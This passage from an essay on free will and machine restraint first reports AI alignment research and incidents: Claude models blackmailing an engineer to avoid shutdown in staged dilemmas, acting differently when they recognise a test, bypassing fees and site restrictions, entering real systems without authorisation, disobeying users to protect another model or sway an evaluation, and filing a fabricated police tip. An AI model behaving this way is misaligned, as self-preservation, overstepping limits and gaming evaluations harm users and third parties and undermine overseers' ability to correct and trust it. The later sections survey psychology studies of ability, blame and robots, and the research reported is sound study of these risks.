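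A robot whose planning software treats people as walls is like the unaware robot. A language model is much harder to make unaware of harm because it has learned from human writing, which is full of violence and blackmail. Developers can remove an opportunity for harm by withholding a tool, but the model can still think of using it. They may come closest to making a model unaware by training it on examples in which a harmful option is available but the answer never mentions it.

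### Training a model to reject the option

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in effect compared that kind of training with training on answers that explain why the harmful option is wrong. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average across these scenarios, it chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

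They then trained versions of the model on different sets of examples and repeated the test. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Millions of tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | 0 | 22% |
| An assistant behaves well in a similar dilemma | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 | About 3% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 85 | About 1% |
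| An assistant advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

In the first set of examples, the assistant never took the unethical option, but it often just ignored it. To get better answers for a second set, the researchers added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, then removed them before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, so the difference in results seems to come from the additional reasoning in the second.

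The advice examples were the most efficient, although none of them put the assistant itself in a tempting situation. Claude wrote the answers in them and then revised them to fit its constitution, which Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes as an in-depth account of the personality Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without the revision, the model still chose the unethical option 19% of the time.

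This is some evidence that a machine trained to weigh a harmful option and reject it is more reliable than one trained to pass over it. It does not show that the model refrains for the reasons it gives. The training examples gave their reasons as explanations to a user, and a model might learn to produce good explanations and good conduct together without either causing the other. Reading what models write may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

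Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described a character's decisions and feelings, and none was specifically about blackmail. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good responses.

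The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to do best on the blackmail test, which is some evidence that they had adopted its values and not just learned to recite them. But the trained models gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did this. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully identify with the character of Claude. On Frankfurt's account, knowing which values one is supposed to have is different from endorsing them, and the gap between the answers may be a sign that the models know the values without fully endorsing them. This evidence is weak because a model's answers about itself may not reflect what guides its conduct.

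### How far the training reaches

The unwilling robot is designed to care about its owner wherever he is, but trained restraint may cover only situations like those in the training. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Lindsey writes that such training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

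OpenAI has had more encouraging results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company's researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviors such as deception and flattery. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests unrelated to health. This is compatible with Lindsey's view, because a model can improve on most tests and still behave badly in situations the tests don't cover.

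Bad training can also have narrow effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing to help with a terrorist plot, unless the situation looked like another graded task. By contrast, when Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code in 2025, it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

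A household robot might avoid hurting its owner in the kitchen but break his arm in the garage. We would then doubt that it ever had the goal of keeping him unhurt. It might only have learned to go around people standing in kitchen doorways. The range of situations in which a machine avoids doing harm is therefore evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything, as well as of how safe it is.

### Why tests cannot show that a machine never will

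Claude Opus 4.5 never chose the unethical option in Anthropic's tests of this kind, but Kutasov and colleagues say that this does not guarantee how it would behave in every situation. Suppose engineers put an arm in front of the household robot 1,000 times and it never breaks one. If the trials are independent and typical of real use, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would break an arm fewer than about three times in 1,000. If its owner blocked the doorway once a day, a robot with a rate just below that could break about one arm a year.

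Tests may not be typical of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios of this sort. The model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. Test results can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

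Engineers can check the unwilling robot's ranking instead of relying on tests, but nobody can yet read a language model's goals that completely. So no existing model is known to be a machine that never does harm, and several have done things their makers tried to prevent.

### What went wrong on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

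When a restrained machine does something like this, we might say that it was able to do so all along, that it wanted something else more, or that it malfunctioned. The first explanation is compatible with the other two, because whatever caused the act, the machine was able to do it in a thin sense. Whether it was able to do it on purpose, knowing what it was doing, remains an open question.

Some of the cases look like mistakes. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions in one test to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This does not show that the model could bring itself to disobey. Similarly, if the unwilling robot broke an arm because it mistook it for a rubber prop, that would not show that the robot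 could choose to do harm.

More serious incidents also involved a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. This excuses a model less if it had evidence that the systems were real and carried on, because the false instructions then explain less of what it did.

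Other cases look more like a conflict between goals. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it cannot finish a task as given. Claude Mythos 5, for example, twice found a way to get data without paying a required fee. If it recognised the fee as a restriction, it seems to have given more weight to finishing the task than to respecting the fee.

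Competing goals are easier to see in the staged dilemmas. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model writes that using an engineer's affair as leverage might count as blackmail, calls this an ethical grey area, and decides to go ahead because a shutdown would keep it from serving its main goal. Anthropic also describes cases where models disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. One way to test this explanation is to remove the competing goal and see whether the misconduct stops. If correcting a false belief stops it instead, the misconduct was probably a mistake.

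A false tip to the Philadelphia police fits neither explanation well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form with an invented sighting near the scene. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, it resembled the unaware robot, because the possibility that a detective would act on the tip played no part in what it did.

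### Whether a failure is a malfunction

A shove from the unwilling robot would be a malfunction, because its ranking defines what it does when it works properly. A language model has no such ranking. Anthropic is fixing or removing training tasks that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, which suggests that some of these failures came from what the model had learned. We could still call them all malfunctions by judging the model against its makers' intentions, but a dog that has learned to beg because its owner feeds it at the table is not malfunctioning when it begs, even if the owner wanted a dog that didn't.

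Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model, given the same emails, can refuse in one run and blackmail someone in the next. If it blackmails someone in one run out of a hundred, it is hard to maintain that it was unable to do so in the other ninety-nine.

Chance also makes it hard to give the model much credit for any one of those refusals, as with Clara and her key. But training that reduces the rate from 22% to 1% has changed the model's tendency, and the model seems to deserve credit, if it deserves any, more for that tendency than for a single choice.

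Van Inwagen's argument about indefensible acts concerns agents whose attitude to the act is settled. It does not fit a language model well, because its output may describe blackmail as unethical in one run and as a grey area in another. In this respect the model is more like a fairly decent person who has lapses than like the unwilling robot.

Makers can add a device to block harm that a model's training fails to prevent. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new protective measures blocked every case from its October report when the company tested them. A model with both the training and the device is like Jones in Frankfurt's example, where Black intervenes only if Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes. The model's restraint may still be its own whenever the device doesn't intervene.

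In the Philadelphia case, a spam filter flagged the tip before any detective received it. The police still objected to "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information" as if it came from someone with knowledge of the murder. They also made a complaint that only Anthropic could answer, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

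## What people judge about ability, desire and robots

Many arguments about free will depend on what most people would say about a case. The reviewer of van Inwagen's essays expects that a woman who had no wish to press a button would say she was able to press it. Alvarez thinks people often say "cannot" when they only mean that an option is unacceptable. Psychologists and some philosophers have tested claims like these by describing people and robots to volunteers and asking what they could do, whether they were free and how much they were to blame.

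### Acting against a desire

In 2015 Tamar Kushnir and colleagues asked American four- and six-year-olds whether people can choose not to do something they want to do, or to do something they don't want to. According to Flanagan and Kushnir (2022), in *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, four-year-olds think desires make people act, so nobody is free to resist a tempting food or overcome a strong fear. Older children increasingly think people can do these things, perhaps because another desire pulls them the other way. Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, asked 67 Chinese children of the same ages similar questions. In both countries, six-year-olds credited people with more choice than four-year-olds did.

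The four-year-olds would presumably agree with van Inwagen that Nightingale, who is desperate for a call, is not able to let the phone ring. The older children need not disagree with him, because he also thinks people can do otherwise when they are torn. To test his view, an experimenter would have to describe someone who has no desire at all to do otherwise, such as a decent mother who could break her child's arm.

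When children said that someone had a choice, 84% of their explanations mentioned something else the person could do, and only 4% mentioned a general freedom to decide for oneself. These figures may give little support to the view that free will requires alternatives, because a child who has just said that someone could act differently will naturally explain that answer by giving an example.

### Acts that seem impossible because they are wrong

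Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, asked adults whether it was possible for people facing a problem to do various things. In one scenario, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and he will miss his flight unless he thinks of something. The 144 events included ordinary ones, such as hailing a taxi, and ones that were physically impossible (teleporting to the airport), improbable (fixing the car by banging on it), irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride) or immoral (sneaking onto public transport). Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had time to think.

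Phillips's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, in TheScienceBreaker, reports that the hurried group called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, while the other group rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral acts, as many as half under time pressure and a quarter with time to think. The figures may differ because the first article includes irrational acts, for which the effect was weaker. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the basic result in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the study's plan before any data were collected.

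People who answer quickly therefore tend to confuse what someone can't do with what he shouldn't do. The result for irrational acts comes closer to a confusion of "cannot" with "would never", since selling a car for one ride isn't wrong, but hardly anyone would do it. However, the experimenters varied the act and not what Josh wanted, so we can't tell whether an act also seems impossible when the person has no desire to do it.

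The wording of the question also matters, because only answers about what is possible, or what Josh could do, bear directly on ability. Phillips (2017) reports similar results when the question used "could", "might" or "may". But someone who denies that Josh might sneak onto a train could be predicting what he will do, and someone who denies that he may do it could mean that it is forbidden.

With time to think, most participants accepted that wrong acts are possible. This gives some support to Vihvelin's view that someone may be able to do something they can't bring themselves to do. But nothing in the story keeps Josh from trying to sneak onto a train, whereas Lehrer's man has an aversion that keeps him from reaching for the candy. People could consistently say that Josh is able to sneak onto the train and that Lehrer's man is unable to take the candy.

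Phillips suggests that people start on open-ended problems with a short list of options that would both work and be worth taking. Cushman thinks this may help them behave well, because once someone admits that a wrong act is possible, it may start to tempt her. If they are right, decent people in everyday life are often more like the unaware robot than the unwilling one. Unlike the unaware robot, they can add the missing option as soon as somebody mentions it. The evidence is indirect, because the participants judged what other people could do and made no choices of their own.

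Phillips and Cushman also found that judgments about whether someone was forced to act followed people's quick judgments of what was possible rather than their considered ones. A person might therefore say that the unwilling robot was forced to go round by the hall, since the only other route was through someone's arm, and still agree on reflection that the other route was possible. She would probably say the same about a human carrying the tea, so her remark would not show that the robot was less free than a human.

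### Which machines people blame

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle wanted to know whether people think free will comes from having a soul or from being able to choose. In their first experiment, 197 online volunteers read about a character who broke rules in seven ways (Brown University, 2014). The character was an ordinary human, a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The volunteers rated how much blame the character deserved each time, then answered questions about its abilities and whether it had a soul.

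Volunteers generally said that both humans had souls, but that only the ordinary one of the two had free will. They thought the cyborg had free will but no soul. They blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, and the human without self-control and the robot least. The best predictors of how much free will and blame they attributed to a character were whether they thought it could choose and act intentionally and whether they thought it was free from others' control.

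In a second experiment, 124 other volunteers read about characters with a soul, the ability to choose, both or neither. Although 68% of them believed in souls, whether a character had one contributed only 7% to predicting their judgments of free will and nothing to predicting their judgments of blame.

People blamed the cyborg despite its mechanical body, so they probably blamed the robot less because they thought it could not choose. In a separate paper, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) report that trying to change people's general beliefs about free will has little or no effect on their moral judgments. Monroe and colleagues think this is because people judge whether the particular wrongdoer could choose, without consulting any general theory.

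Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, used Monroe's research to design a simulated robot. They describe the research as showing that people regard a choice as free when it is intentional, unconstrained and fits the agent's desires. In their simulation, the robot intends to help an injured comrade, but a virus takes over its movements and makes it assault him. They then gave the robot a way to monitor whether its actions came from its own intentions, which allowed it to stop the hijacking.

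The assault meets none of these conditions, so most people would presumably not call it the robot's free choice. The unwilling robot is harder to judge because it acts on a desire that its makers installed. Someone who cares mainly about whether the robot's action matches its desire might call it free, but someone who cares more about whether others control it might not. The volunteers' answer about control would also depend on whether they distinguished operating a robot from programming it and leaving it alone.

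### Whether it matters that someone programmed the robot

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall varied how robots had come to act as they did. In their first experiment, 324 undergraduates at Georgia State University read about either humans or robots that looked and behaved exactly like humans. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that the robots were programmed in advance with all the information they would need. The students then rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7. The free will score combined their ratings of eight statements, including that the robots could make choices, could do otherwise and were in control of what they did.

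The robots scored well below the humans on free will and moral responsibility, though near the middle of the scale on average. None of the scores differed detectably between robots that had learned and robots that came fully programmed. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the students may have cared more about other features of the robots, or may have still assumed that all robots are fully programmed, even when they read that the robot had learned.

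Another explanation is that the descriptions were about what the robots knew, not what they wanted. The main example was whether a robot learned languages by talking to people or already had every language in its program. A person who learned French in her sleep would be just as free to decide what to say in it. The result therefore doesn't show whether people would care that the unwilling robot's makers installed its concern for its owner.

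Flanagan and colleagues came closer to this question in a 2021 study, which Flanagan and Kushnir summarise. Adults and children aged five to seven heard about a robot that always played science games because someone had programmed it to, or about a boy who always played them because he liked them. Everyone expected both to choose a science game over a history game. When the science game was broken, the children expected the robot to play something else, against its programming, but the adults did not. In another version, a playmate cried whenever she had to play science games. The adults expected the boy to take this into account and the robot not to, while the children were evenly split about the robot.

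This experiment compared a robot with a program to a human with a liking, so two things changed at once. The adults may have thought that a program is harder to resist than a liking, or just that a robot wouldn't care if someone cried. The participants were also predicting what the player would do, which does not show what they thought it could do.

In another study, Flanagan and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 11 about choice directly. The children heard about a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and a humanoid robot called Nao, each programmed to do an ordinary task, and said whether each had to do its task or could choose to do something else. Children under eight were more likely than older ones to say that the machine could choose. They were also more likely to say so when doing the task would harm someone, whereas older children tended to say that the machine's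 programming left it no choice.

As children get older, then, they become more willing to say that people can act against their desires and less willing to say that machines can act against their programs. The unwilling robot's concern for its owner seems to be both a desire and part of a program. Adults might say that the robot cannot hurt its owner if they are told that its makers programmed it not to, but that it could and never would if they are told that it cares about him. An experimenter could test this by giving each description to a different group, then asking both groups whether the robot is able to break his arm and whether it ever would. If the two groups gave different answers about ability, people would be treating how the robot came to want something as a fact about what it can do.

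### Whether the robot has to feel anything

In a 2015 study, Joshua Shepherd described humanoid robots to participants. One of the robots, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants who read that the robots felt pain, had emotions and deliberated consciously tended to call Sal free and responsible for what it did. Those who read that the robots had no such experiences tended not to.

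Nahmias and colleagues found a weaker effect in their second experiment, with 278 students. Students who read that the robots were conscious rated the robots' free will slightly higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). They did not hold the robots more responsible or think them better at reasoning. Shepherd's participants judged a particular act, which may be easier than judging what a whole class of imaginary robots can do.

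Nahmias and colleagues then looked for what connected consciousness with free will in the students' answers. The description of the robots had its largest effect on whether students thought the robots could experience sounds and smells. But students' judgments about free will seemed to depend mainly on whether they thought the robots could feel emotions, both simple ones like fear and social ones like guilt. Nahmias and colleagues had expected this, because they think that nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing, and that a free agent must care about what it chooses. On their view, the unwilling robot would lack free will if it felt nothing, even if its goal of keeping its owner unhurt met the functional test for a desire.

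The experiment gives only limited support to this as a description of how people think. A student inclined to see the robots as people might have credited them with both guilt and free will without thinking that one depends on the other. A better test would change a robot's capacity for guilt while keeping its sensations the same.

### What these judgments are evidence for

Nahmias and colleagues defend the use of ordinary people's judgments. Philosophers often present common intuitions as evidence for their theories, so they should check whether those intuitions really are common. If a theory conflicts with them, its defenders should explain why people are mistaken. Shepherd, in *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, describes another possible use. The psychology behind philosophers' shared concept of free will might explain why they still cannot agree, even though they understand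 one another's accounts quite well.

What most people say is evidence if the dispute is about the word "able", because the word means what its speakers use it to mean. If nearly everyone agreed, after thinking about it, that Lehrer's man is unable to take the candy, a philosopher who said that he is able to would have to explain what she meant. But a survey could not show whether blame requires ability in that sense, or whether determinism takes it away. Most people could be wrong about those questions, just as most people might wrongly believe that heavy stones fall faster than light ones.

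It is also hard to know which answers to count. Phillips treats the quick judgment that wrong acts are impossible as a useful error, which assumes that the slower judgment is correct. That assumption is probably right, but the experiment shows only that the two judgments differ. In other experiments, some participants who said that determinism rules out responsibility seem to have misunderstood determinism to mean that people's thoughts and desires have no effect on what they do. Compatibilists don't believe that determinism implies this, so these answers don't count against compatibilism.

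Experiments are more useful for checking a philosopher's claims about common sense. Van Inwagen's argument about Henry's cat, for example, relies on the claim that Henry should have fed the cat only if he was able to. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* found that people say someone has a moral obligation whether or not he is able to meet it, but that their judgments of blame depend heavily on ability. People therefore seem to reject van Inwagen's claim but accept something close to his conclusion. He could still say that it is pointless to advise a man to do what he can't, whatever people call his obligation, and answering him would take an argument rather than another survey.

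Most participants in the robot studies only imagined the machines, and they answered before chatbots based on language models were widely used. Flanagan and Kushnir think that children who grow up with interactive machines might keep treating them as free in some sense, even when they know that the machines follow programs. If so, a future generation might say that the unwilling robot can choose to break its owner's arm, while their grandparents say that it can't. The two groups might mean different things by "can", or one might be mistaken, but the robot's abilities would be the same either way.
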